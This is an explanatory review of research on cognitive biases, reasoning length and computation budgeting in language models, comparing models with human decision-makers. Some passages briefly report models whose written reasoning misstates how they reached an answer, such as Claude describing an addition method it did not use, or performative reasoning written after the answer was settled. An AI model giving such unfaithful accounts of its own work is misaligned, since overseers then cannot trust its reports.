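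Current models commit the conjunction fallacy less often than people in some tests. Jhang cites a 2026 study in which GPT-5 committed it in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. In new problems that Jhang wrote, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on its higher reasoning setting, on average correctly rated the combination as less likely than its less likely part.

Those models were a little less consistent when they judged the statements in separate conversations than when they saw them all together. Across four model settings, separating the statements raised the rating of the combination relative to the single statement by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points. Seeing the statements side by side makes the logical rule easier to apply.

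Familiarity with the problem can matter much more. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model designed for fast decisions. Jev returns a choice and a probability for each option without generating text, so it cannot work through a problem in writing. It answered a classic conjunction problem correctly in all 500 attempts and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. Across 30 further versions, it was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right on 11 of these versions and always wrong on nine, so it was not simply guessing.

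Computational cost could explain why Jev fails on unfamiliar problems, and its training text could explain why it succeeds on a famous one. However, Imperatrice and colleagues did not compare Jev with a similar model that could reason in writing. Jev's fast answers were not always biased. It was right in all 4,500 responses to nine trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and it never chose to continue a bad investment because of money already spent. Its recommended prison sentence changed by only 0.3 months when an irrelevant throw of two dice totaled nine instead of three, compared with 2.5 months in an experiment on legal professionals.

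### Copied shortcuts and useful ones

Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, tried to separate the two accounts directly. They distinguish "instrumental" use of a heuristic, which matches effort to the task and the available resources, from "mimetic absorption" of heuristics from human data. An instrumental heuristic should appear mainly when full computation is difficult, while an absorbed one should appear regardless of difficulty.

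They began with the Linda problem and GPT-4-Turbo, running 100 trials of each version:

- When they changed only Linda's name, the model never committed the fallacy.
- When they gave it a paragraph about a hobby and named the writer, it judged her more likely to have a certain occupation and that hobby than to have the occupation in 73% of trials.
- When they asked whether the paragraph was more likely to be by a woman with the occupation or by one with the occupation and the hobby, it chose the more specific description in 96%.

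In another version, the model had to say whether a text was more likely to be by "a Large Language Model" or by a particular one. It made the error of choosing the particular model in 58% of trials when that model was GPT-3 and in 54% when it was GPT-4, but never for models it was unlikely to know, such as Gemini.

Mukherjee and Chang take these results as evidence of absorption, but they did not vary the amount of computation, so the errors could also come from a quick judgment of similarity that takes less computation than applying the rule. When they reminded the model that anyone who fits the narrower description also fits the broader one, it corrected itself. The 96% figure may also overstate the fallacy. Someone who likes hiking is more likely to write a given paragraph about hiking than someone chosen only by occupation, and the model may have been judging who was more likely to write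 the paragraph instead of which description was more likely to fit its writer.

Their other main experiment did vary the difficulty. In a beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Suppose the fraction is 0.9. The average cannot exceed 100, so no sensible player picks more than 90. If everyone realises this, nobody should pick more than 81, and so on. After n rounds of this reasoning, the highest number left is

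100 · 0.9ⁿ

Continuing forever leads to zero, the usual textbook answer. Mukherjee and Chang told each model how many rounds to carry out and that all other players were copies with the same instructions. If the calculation was too difficult, a model could skip it and answer zero. The table gives the average picks.

| Rounds of reasoning | Highest number left | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
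| 1 | 90.0 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| 6 | 53.1 | 25.5 | 43.9 |
| 11 | 31.4 | 8.6 | 26.8 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |
| 21 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 26 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 4.4 |

GPT-4's average pick fell from 43% of the highest number left after one round to 15% after 26, as we would expect if it resorted to zero more often when the calculation was longer. GPT-4-Turbo seems to have kept calculating, but it made two kinds of mistake that don't show in its averages. With 26 rounds, more than 55% of its picks were 0.1 or lower, so the rest must have averaged at least 9.5, above the highest number left.

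Mukherjee and Chang attribute GPT-4's greater reliance on zero to its smaller context window, 8,192 tokens compared with 128,000. This is doubtful, because the problem fitted easily into either window and both models could write about 4,000 tokens. Telling the models that they could write more than 3,000 words was a more relevant test. With a fraction of 0.9, this instruction raised GPT-4's average for every number of rounds, for example from 8.6 to 27.2 for 11 rounds, although Mukherjee and Chang saw no pattern in the results. The increase is modest support for the cost account, since no such pattern appeared with a fraction of 0.5.

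Imitation and computational cost may both contribute to these biases. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the models learned to answer zero from explanations of the game, not from how people play it. A model can learn a shortcut from its training text, and the difficulty of the calculation can then determine when the model uses it.

More recent models do not play as people do unless asked to. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When the target was half the average, people picked about 27 on average, Claude Sonnet 4 picked 12.7 and Llama-4-Maverick picked 2. The best pick against those people would have been about 13.5, so a lower pick was not necessarily better play. The models picked higher numbers when told to act angry or unreflective, as people in those states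 do. They had evidently learned something about human behaviour but did not adopt it by default.

The models also missed a shortcut that would have saved them work. With two players and a target of two thirds of the average, the lower number always wins, so zero cannot lose. If the picks are 20 and 30, for example, the target is 16.7, so 20 is closer. The models picked low numbers in this game, but none explained why zero was the safest choice.

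### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) changed how models were trained, rather than the difficulty of a task, to find out whether biases come from pretraining, fine-tuning or chance. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two models with public training data, whose usual fine-tuning had pushed some biases in opposite directions. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50 for this bias and the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32.

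The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own usual data and on the other's, a method they call cross-tuning. T5's usual data, Flan, combine more than 1,000 language tasks, mostly single questions with answers. OLMo's usual data, Tulu-2, consist of conversations. The researchers trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which gave 12 models. The seeds changed the order of the examples and the starting values of the trained weights. To save computation, the researchers trained a limited set of added weights and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples.

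They then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to neutral and bias-triggering questions, again on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of the scores varied a good deal by chance. OLMo's scores for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 after three runs on the same Tulu-2 data with different random seeds. The next table shows averages over the three seeds for five of the biases.

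| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Hindsight | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first four biases depended mainly on the pretrained model and changed little when the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data. Loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains, depended on the fine-tuning data instead.

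Itzhak and colleagues compared whole patterns by treating each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space. Models with different pretraining were on average 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. For fine-tuning data, the difference was only 4%. They also used the silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near zero means the groups overlap. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.10, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03, and random grouping scored 0.01.

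Pretraining therefore had the larger influence, but the low scores mean the groups still overlapped heavily. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on a different collection of conversations.

This result traces much of the bias to pretraining, but it doesn't show whether the cause is imitation or computational cost. OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they also differ in size, architecture and training objective. OLMo predicts the next token, while T5 learned to fill in missing passages and reads its input in both directions. Any of these differences could have produced different biases. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are more alike in size and design, so architecture is a less likely explanation for their differences, but their developers have not published the pretraining text. The experiment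 also didn't include the long reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, so it doesn't show how much that training changes a bias.

### Biases that people do not share

Some results fit neither account well, because the bias runs in the opposite direction to the human one. In Kraishan's tests, the framing score averaged −0.34 and was negative for all seven models. Jhang found a smaller reversal of hindsight bias, the human tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. When Jhang told models the outcome and asked them to set it aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated that outcome slightly less likely than when they hadn't been told it.

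Kraishan suggests that fine-tuning models to give rational answers may have made them overcorrect for human biases. This is plausible, but the framing result comes from only five scenarios, and the fine-tuned OLMo had strongly positive framing scores on the same benchmark. The direction of the framing effect may also depend on the wording. In Imperatrice and colleagues' study, describing outcomes as losses raised the probability that Jev gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points in a classic problem and lowered it by 11 points in an edited one.

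Pretraining the same network on different texts would test the imitation account more directly. Itzhak and colleagues considered this but judged it too expensive, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment on these decision biases. A small version might be affordable. Researchers could train one copy of a network on ordinary text and another on text without examples of people being swayed by anchors, then test both with and without written reasoning. If models only imitate, filtering the text should reduce anchoring with or without reasoning. If computational cost is the whole explanation, filtering should make little difference and reasoning should reduce anchoring equally in both copies. If models learn the shortcut from text and computational cost determines when they use it, reasoning should reduce anchoring more in the copy trained on ordinary text.

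## Reasoning length compared with human response time

If the need to economize on computation shapes language models as it shapes people, the problems that take people longest should also take models the most computation. Researchers can test this by giving people and reasoning models the same problems, timing the people, and counting the tokens each model writes before it answers. A token count is a rough measure of serial computation because each token takes one more run through the network's layers. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025) explains that timing the model would be less useful because its speed depends more on the hardware than on the problem.

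### The match across seven tasks

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people with DeepSeek-R1 on seven tasks. Two were sums, written in digits or in words, and two were formal logic. The others were relational reasoning (such as working out who is tallest from a few comparisons), intuitive judgments about everyday causes, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

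The correlation, r, between people's response times and the number of tokens R1 used averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across the seven task averages. An r of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and an r of 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Arithmetic took people the least time and R1 the fewest tokens, while the ARC puzzles took the most of both. Five other reasoning models gave similar results.

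The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only seven points and the tasks differ widely. Almost any system that works step by step would need more steps to transform a grid than to add two numbers. The correlation within tasks is a stricter test. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other predicts, so R1's token counts predicted about a third of the variation in response times within a typical task.

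Longer problems also take longer to read, so Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, removed the effect of length before comparing 120 people with eight models on 160 very short stories. Each story had a beginning, an end and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The solver chooses whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance.

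Arthur chose these stories because nothing in their form reveals which are difficult. With formal logic, a model could learn that arguments containing "some A are not B" usually come with long solutions, and write more even when it didn't need to. On the stories, the correlation between reasoning length and people's response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across the seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model from which R1 was built, had a correlation of 0.20 compared with R1's 0.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averaging over 25 runs raised one model's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, so studies that use a single run may underestimate the correlation.

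People and models also failed on similar stories. People were right 82.5% of the time on the stories that R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, slightly worse than guessing. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning and had not simply memorised the answers. But the stories came from a data set whose makers had kept the explanations that were hardest for a language model to tell apart. Where people and models both prefer the "wrong" explanation, the official answer may be debatable.

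The match was weaker when questions had no official answer. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people and eight reasoning models to rate how likely one event was to follow from another, such as worse traffic after an accident on a highway. The highest correlation between any model's reasoning length and people's response times was 0.25. Reasoning length was more closely related to how much people disagreed, with a correlation of 0.50 for Gemini 3. People's response times included reading and moving a slider, which may have obscured part of the match. Still, a model may write more about a question because the question is open to several interpretations, even if people answer it quickly.

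### Three objections and the replies

The journal that published the seven-task study later published three letters criticising it, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. Hu and Wang (2026) summarise the exchange in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* and add their own experiment.

Ivan Vankov and colleagues argued that the length of a model's reasoning may reflect learned verbosity. When they changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about problems as simple as 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning length is linked to accuracy and rises with features that make a problem more complex. A model can write too much about every problem and still write more about the harder ones.

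The effect on accuracy may also be small partly because the tasks are easy, since a model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little room to improve. Arthur compared low and high effort on the stories and found that accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 86.3% overall, but from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the stories that people found hardest.

Hu and Wang used arithmetic to look for finer evidence of learned verbosity. They compared sums that differed only in whether they used addition or subtraction, needed a carry, had two numbers or three, or had one digit or two. Two GPT-OSS models, each at three effort settings, wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Much of this is to be expected, since more digits and more numbers give a model more to copy out. The carry is a better test because a sum can need one without being any longer. People took significantly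 longer over carries when the sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern.

This is hard to explain as uniform padding, although the models could have learned it by imitating worked sums.

Yueqing Hu, who co-wrote *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, raised a different objection in a 2026 letter, arguing that written steps may help a model produce the text that follows without recording the computation behind its answer. For example, Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described a method it had not used. De Varda and colleagues answered that the length of the reasoning can measure how much work a problem takes even if the steps don't describe that work accurately. People's accounts of their own thinking are also unreliable, but the time they take to respond is still informative.

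This reply works only if the amount of text corresponds to the amount of work. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that a model's final answer could be decoded from its activations long before its text revealed the answer, especially on easy recall questions. It reports more evidence of real reasoning on difficult questions that needed several steps. Tokens written after the model has settled on an answer add to the count without adding much to the work. If easy questions have a larger share of such tokens, the counts understate how much more computation hard questions need. The counts would still rank problems correctly in many cases, but they would be a poor measure of the computation each problem needs. Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to test whether reasoning length tracks difficulty, and in *Performative Thinking?* they called the correlation "brittle".

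Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can have similar profiles of behaviour and work in entirely different ways, and compared people and models to a bird and a car. This objection would apply even if token counts measured work perfectly. De Varda and colleagues accept that the correlation does not reveal a shared algorithm. They present it as a similarity in how a problem's demands affect the two systems, which still needs an explanation.

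Equal weighting and take-the-best show that a shared ranking of problems is weak evidence of a shared method. Suppose that problems offer 2, 4, 8 or 16 cues, and that take-the-best stops halfway down the list on average. Someone who uses equal weighting reads all the cues, and someone who uses take-the-best reads 1, 2, 4 and 8 on average, so the correlation between their average counts is exactly 1. Yet they can reach opposite answers, as in the example of the two imaginary cities.

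### Changing the effort setting

The correlation between reasoning length and human response time would be more convincing if researchers could change one of them and predict how the correlation would change. Hu and Wang varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B between low, medium and high. They used six of the original seven tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles because these may depend more on vision than on verbal reasoning. The correlation across tasks was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Within tasks, the average match was also nearly identical at all three settings.

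Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens among problems, while the effort setting only imposes an upper limit. But on arithmetic, the models used about as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, and on the other tasks the setting changed token counts only slightly compared with the differences between tasks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether token counts would still match human response times if the amount of reasoning changed substantially.

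Even a large change in length need not have affected the result. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of token counts and response times within each task. If a setting multiplies every token count C by the same number k, then

log(kC) = log k + log C

Multiplying every answer's length by k adds the constant log k to each log length, which does not change the correlation. A setting that doubled the length of every answer would therefore produce the same r, whatever the extra tokens did. Only a setting that lengthened some answers proportionally more than others could change r.

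The statistical evidence was also inconclusive. Hu and Wang calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured "no difference between settings" by about 2.4 to 1, short of the 3 to 1 that researchers usually require to call evidence moderate. Each comparison had only 12 pairs of correlations, from two models and six tasks.

### Learning to reason by imitation

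Changing a model's training had a much larger effect. Developers often make small reasoning models by distillation, which here means fine-tuning a "student" model to reproduce the written reasoning of a larger "teacher". If human-like reasoning lengths were just a feature of the teacher's writing style, a student that copied the style well should have them too.

In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same six tasks. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with six student models distilled from it, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, and with standard versions of the same six models that had not been trained on R1's output.

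| Models | Average correlation with human response times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six students of R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Standard versions of those six models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |

The student models' reasoning lengths matched human response times much less closely than their teacher's did, and less closely than the standard models' did. But the students were more accurate on average than the standard models, so a model can get better at solving problems while its reasoning lengths become less like human response times.

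The students had copied the teacher's general mix of long and short answers without learning which problems should get the long ones. Across problems, their effort correlated with R1's at only 0.32. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning favours long reasoning only if it helps to reach a correct answer, whereas imitation weights every token equally, including filler.

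This is a plausible explanation for the students' failure, and it counts against treating R1's reasoning lengths as a style that any imitator could pick up. Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that human-like cognition is a product of active reinforcement, but their own table makes this doubtful. DeepSeek-V3 and the standard models achieved most of R1's correlation when told to think step by step, without the training that turned V3 into R1. Arthur likewise found no reliable difference between R1 and V3. R1 is also far larger than any of its students, so size may partly explain the gap between them.

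Hu and colleagues also report that the students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the standard models, and say that this factor is the same regardless of difficulty. A constant multiplier cannot explain the weaker match, because multiplying the length of every answer by the same number doesn't change correlations. Distillation must also have changed the relative lengths of the students' answers within each task.

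### When to stop working on a hard problem

Two solvers can agree about which problems are hard and still differ in when they give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) distinguishes registering difficulty, which means working longer on harder problems, from allocating further work once a problem has proved hard. Wang reanalysed data released by de Varda and colleagues, comparing successful attempts with failed ones.

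The main comparison used 400 ARC puzzles and 4,091 human attempts. Reasoning models tended to write more about the puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were low (0.16 to 0.30). The difference appeared when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. This comparison is necessary because hard puzzles produce both longer attempts and more failures, so failed attempts would look long even if nobody persisted with them.

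People's successful attempts at a puzzle lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Their failed attempts also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful attempts of similar length.

Records of what people did on the grid suggest that some gave up early while others kept trying and failed anyway. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. When Wang accounted for the number of edits, the difference in time between successful and failed attempts shrank by about half.

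A resource-rational agent should continue only while another step is worth more than it costs. In the version that Wang uses, the net value of one more step is

𝔼[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ

Here sₜ is the agent's state after t steps, V(sₜ) is the expected utility of stopping there and giving the best answer so far, and κ is the cost of the next step. Suppose a solution is worth $1 and another minute would raise the chance of finding one by five percentage points, so the minute is worth five cents. A person who could earn 20 cents in that time should give up, while a model whose training did not penalize tokens would have reason to continue. People and models may also expect different amounts of progress from further work, and the data cannot distinguish this from a difference in κ.

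The data have other limits. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model. The human data do not identify individuals, so the longer successes could come from people who are both more patient and more skilled. The models also failed most of the puzzles. R1, for example, got 237 of its 298 scored attempts wrong.

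The pattern held less well on other tasks. In intuitive reasoning, the models' failed attempts were again longer than their successful ones, but the difference for people was small enough to be due to chance. In relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. The models' result reversed when he analysed the groups together on the problems they shared. Each model made only five to eight errors, too few to determine which result is correct.

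The ARC result is therefore the best evidence so far that people and models differ in when they stop, and it comes from the same data as the original match. People and models can rank problems by difficulty in the same way and still use different heuristics, because a heuristic includes a rule for when to stop. If giving up saves a person valuable time but saves a model nothing its training rewarded, resource rationality predicts different stopping rules even when both find the same puzzles hard.

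## Whether language models spend computation where it pays

To use computation well, an agent has to decide when to give up, choose a method that suits the problem, and decide how to divide its computation when it has several problems. Language models seem to choose methods fairly sensibly, but they divide computation among problems badly. Training that penalizes computation can make them use it more sparingly.

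### Two ways to find a pair

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tests four language models on a puzzle called the Variable Attribution Task. Each model gets some variables that can be 1 or 0, a list of trials and a logical rule, and has to work out which two variables determine the outcome. If the rule is AND, for example, the outcome is 1 only when those two variables are both 1.

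| Trial | A | B | C | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four variables make six pairs. One strategy is to test the pairs in turn. A and B fit the first two trials but not the third, so the solver moves on to A and C, which fit all three. The other strategy is to go through the trials and eliminate the pairs each one rules out. Trial 1 rules out D, which eliminates three pairs. Trial 2 eliminates the pair B and C, and trial 3 eliminates A and B, leaving A and C. Testing pairs in turn requires remembering only the current pair, while elimination requires keeping track of every pair that is still possible.

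The researchers generated 3,000 puzzles with ten logical rules and between 3 and 16 variables, and gave them to two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking) and two ordinary models from the same families. The models mostly tested pairs when there were only three variables, and used elimination more as the number grew. But the DeepSeek models shifted less towards elimination, and the Qwen models almost never used it, when the rule was XOR (the outcome is 1 when exactly one of the two variables is 1) or its opposite, XNOR.

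This pattern makes sense as a way to save work. If a solver drops each pair at its first mismatch, both strategies compare a wrong pair with the same number of trials, so elimination helps only if it can rule out many pairs together. Suppose a puzzle has 16 variables, which make 120 pairs, and a trial with outcome 1 has eight variables set to 1. Under AND, the solver can cross off the other eight variables, which rules out 92 pairs. Under XOR, the trial cannot rule out any variable, because each could still form the correct pair with a variable of the opposite value.

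Hu and colleagues explain the exception slightly differently, saying that XOR trials allow little pruning. But if half the variables are 1 and every pair is equally likely, an XOR trial rules out about 60 of the 120 pairs on average, compared with 43 for AND. XOR is difficult because a list of variables is no longer enough to keep track of the remaining pairs.

### Whether costs explain the choice

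Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges in these models even though their training reward included no penalty for computation. The evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests. Another language model labelled the strategies, and it agreed with human labels 86% of the time on 100 test responses. The best statistical model of which strategy the models used had a pseudo R² of 0.16, where 0 means predicting no better than the overall frequency of each strategy. Labelling errors would lower this figure, but it still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

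A larger problem is that the researchers did not measure separately how much computation each strategy used. They note that both have the same worst case, and they count the characters in each response, but they don't compare the two strategies on the same puzzle. If elimination gives more right answers on large puzzles, a reward for accuracy alone would favour it, without any trade-off against computation. The models may also have learned from worked puzzles in their training text to use elimination on long lists. A better test would be to instruct a model to use each strategy on the same puzzles, record its accuracy and token count, and check whether it picks the better strategy when free to choose.

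*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that training that rewards only correct answers gives the same reward to a correct answer of 50 tokens as to one of 2,000. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that in one large training run without explicit control of length, the model's responses to simple questions kept getting longer, though it already answered them correctly at the first attempt. This counts against the idea that models learn to use computation economically by themselves, although a model could choose a sensible method and still write too much while using it.

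### Six problems and one budget

When several problems share a budget, tokens spent on one can't be used on the others. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on contests of six problems in mathematics, competitive programming or abstract reasoning. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, in random order and without labels. The researchers measured how much each model normally used on a contest, then set the shared budget at 20% or 80% of that amount. They counted tokens when the model had no tools, and actions such as running a program when it did.

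To find out how well a model could have done, they built a reference allocation from its own results on single problems:

1. The model attempted each problem alone under five limits: 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of its normal use for a whole contest. It made five attempts at each limit, or 25 per problem.
2. The researchers recorded the share of attempts that succeeded at each limit.
3. A program went through every way of giving each of the six problems one of these limits or nothing, which makes 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. Among those that fitted the contest budget, it chose the one with the highest total success rate.

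With a 20% budget, for example, the program could put everything into one hard problem or give four others 5% each. If it solves the hard problem 60% of the time at the 20% limit, and the other four 80%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the time at the 5% limit, splitting the budget gives 2.6 right answers on average instead of 0.6.

The main results compare six models with their references in three subjects and at two budgets, with and without tools, for a total of 72 comparisons. The reference scored higher than the model in 71 of them and tied in the other, where Claude Opus 4.8 had a budget of one counted tool action for six mathematics problems. Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 right answers per contest, though it varied a good deal between subjects. At the 20% budget, Qwen3.7-Max solved 3.54 mathematics problems and its reference solved 3.70, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 1.38 programming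 problems and its reference solved 3.12.

### How hindsight flatters the reference

These gaps overstate what a model could have achieved, because the reference is chosen after the results are known. During a contest, a model has to estimate how hard each problem is, which also uses tokens. Chance also inflates the reference. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of six problems and has enough tokens to attempt only one. After five trial attempts at each, the problem with the best record will show a success rate of about 77% on average, although the true chance of solving any of them is 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the reference as a diagnostic, not a score the model could be sure of reaching.

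The paper also compares the models with an equal division of the budget. Under the 80% budget without tools, equal division beat three of the six models according to the abstract, but four according to the results section. This comparison, too, is generous to equal division, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 25 solo attempts gave the right answer using less than a sixth of the contest budget. If a model solves a problem within that limit in only one attempt out of ten, the problem still has a 93% chance of being counted as solved.

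The effect of order is better evidence of poor allocation, because it needs no reference. The problems came in random order, so the first warranted no more effort on average than the last. Yet under the 20% budget without tools, the models spent between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, depending on the model, when an equal share would have been 17%. Every model was also less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets. A long prompt probably wasn't the main cause, because accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average when two models were shown all six problems but asked to solve just one.

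The models might also have done better by following a simple rule. Wang and colleagues gave three models tools and a 20% budget, and required them to try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. On programming, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 2.60 to 4.10 right answers, and the other two models improved as well. The models used only information available during the contest, so hindsight cannot explain the gain. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, however, the rule lowered scores in four of six cases. One possible reason is that a model can quickly check whether a program works by running it, but may learn little from a brief look at a mathematics problem about whether more effort would solve it.

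Two of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ran with reasoning switched off, which made their normal token use, and therefore their budgets, very small. At the 20% level, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract reasoning problems. Its results there are weak evidence of how a reasoning model would divide a larger budget.

### Ignoring what a question is worth

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model had a single token budget for the whole exam, could see how many points each question was worth, and could answer in any order. To maximise its total score, a model should favour questions that offer many points per token. When tokens are scarce, a 5-point question that takes 500 tokens is a better choice than a 15-point question that takes 3,000.

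The models mostly worked through the exams in order and tended to spend fewer tokens on later questions. On 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and its token count averaged −0.48, while the correlation between its point value and its token count was only 0.11. In one set of ten-question exams, on average almost a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model failed even when it had up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. The models could not have known beforehand which questions these were, but they could have stopped working on them sooner.

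In another test, easy questions were worth the most points, so working in order was a good strategy if the easy questions came first. When the researchers put the hard questions first, the two strongest models still largely worked in order, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points on average.

Fan and colleagues also tested equal division directly instead of reconstructing it from earlier attempts. They gave the model each question in a separate prompt, with an equal share of the budget. Four of the seven models scored higher on five-question exams when they divided the budget themselves, but all seven scored lower on 20-question exams, by an average of 5 points out of 100. Separate prompts also remove the distraction of other questions, which may account for some of the difference.

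Telling the models to plan their budget made them spread it over more questions. The five smaller models seriously attempted 54% of the questions on a 20-question exam, up from 40%, but point values influenced their choices no more than before. A resource-rational agent would have used the plan to choose which questions to skip.

### Putting a price on tokens in training

Developers can make economy part of what training rewards. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, took their reward from the theory of metareasoning:

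reward = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z)

Here x is the question, y the correct answer and z the written reasoning. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability π that the model gives to the correct answer. The last term subtracts a penalty γ for each of the l(z) tokens in the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning raises that probability from 10% to 90%, which counts as 2.2 on this scale, and the penalty is 0.01 per token. The net score is then 1.2 if the reasoning takes 100 tokens and −0.8 if it takes 300.

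The researchers had the model write four chains of reasoning for each question, kept the ones that scored above the average for that question, and fine-tuned the model on them. Because they compared chains only with one another, they could keep a chain even if no reasoning would have been better. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains on reasoning of any length if it leads to a correct answer. The table shows the average number of tokens for questions the model could answer without reasoning ("easy") and questions it could not ("hard").

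| Model and training | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, STaR | 195 | 128 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, with a price | 145 | 72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, standard instruction-tuned version | 222 | 221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, STaR | 202 | 129.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with a price | 139 | 89 |

The token penalty reduced the total number of tokens by 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger one, with accuracy at least as high. De Sabbata and colleagues argue that it also taught the models to use more tokens on harder questions, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the smaller model, the penalty removed about as many tokens from hard questions (50) as from easy ones (56). In the larger model, it reduced tokens by about 31% on both. STaR, which has no token penalty, already produced most of the difference in length between hard and easy questions. The instruction-tuned version showed no such difference.

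Later methods apply similar penalties to models that reason at much greater length. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) compares several of them on a model with 1.5 billion weights. One method, Efficient Reasoning, shortened the average response on a benchmark from 4,882 tokens to 2,821, while accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.0%. If tokens cost $10 per million, the method saves about two cents per question, so it is worthwhile when a right answer is worth less than about $1.70.

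A flat price on every token can have bad effects. As the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains, a short response may be concise because the request was simple, or because the model guessed a popular answer without using the input. Many developers therefore charge only for successful attempts. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, gives a successful run of n tokens a reward of 1 if n is within an allowance N, and otherwise

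1 − α · ln(n / N)

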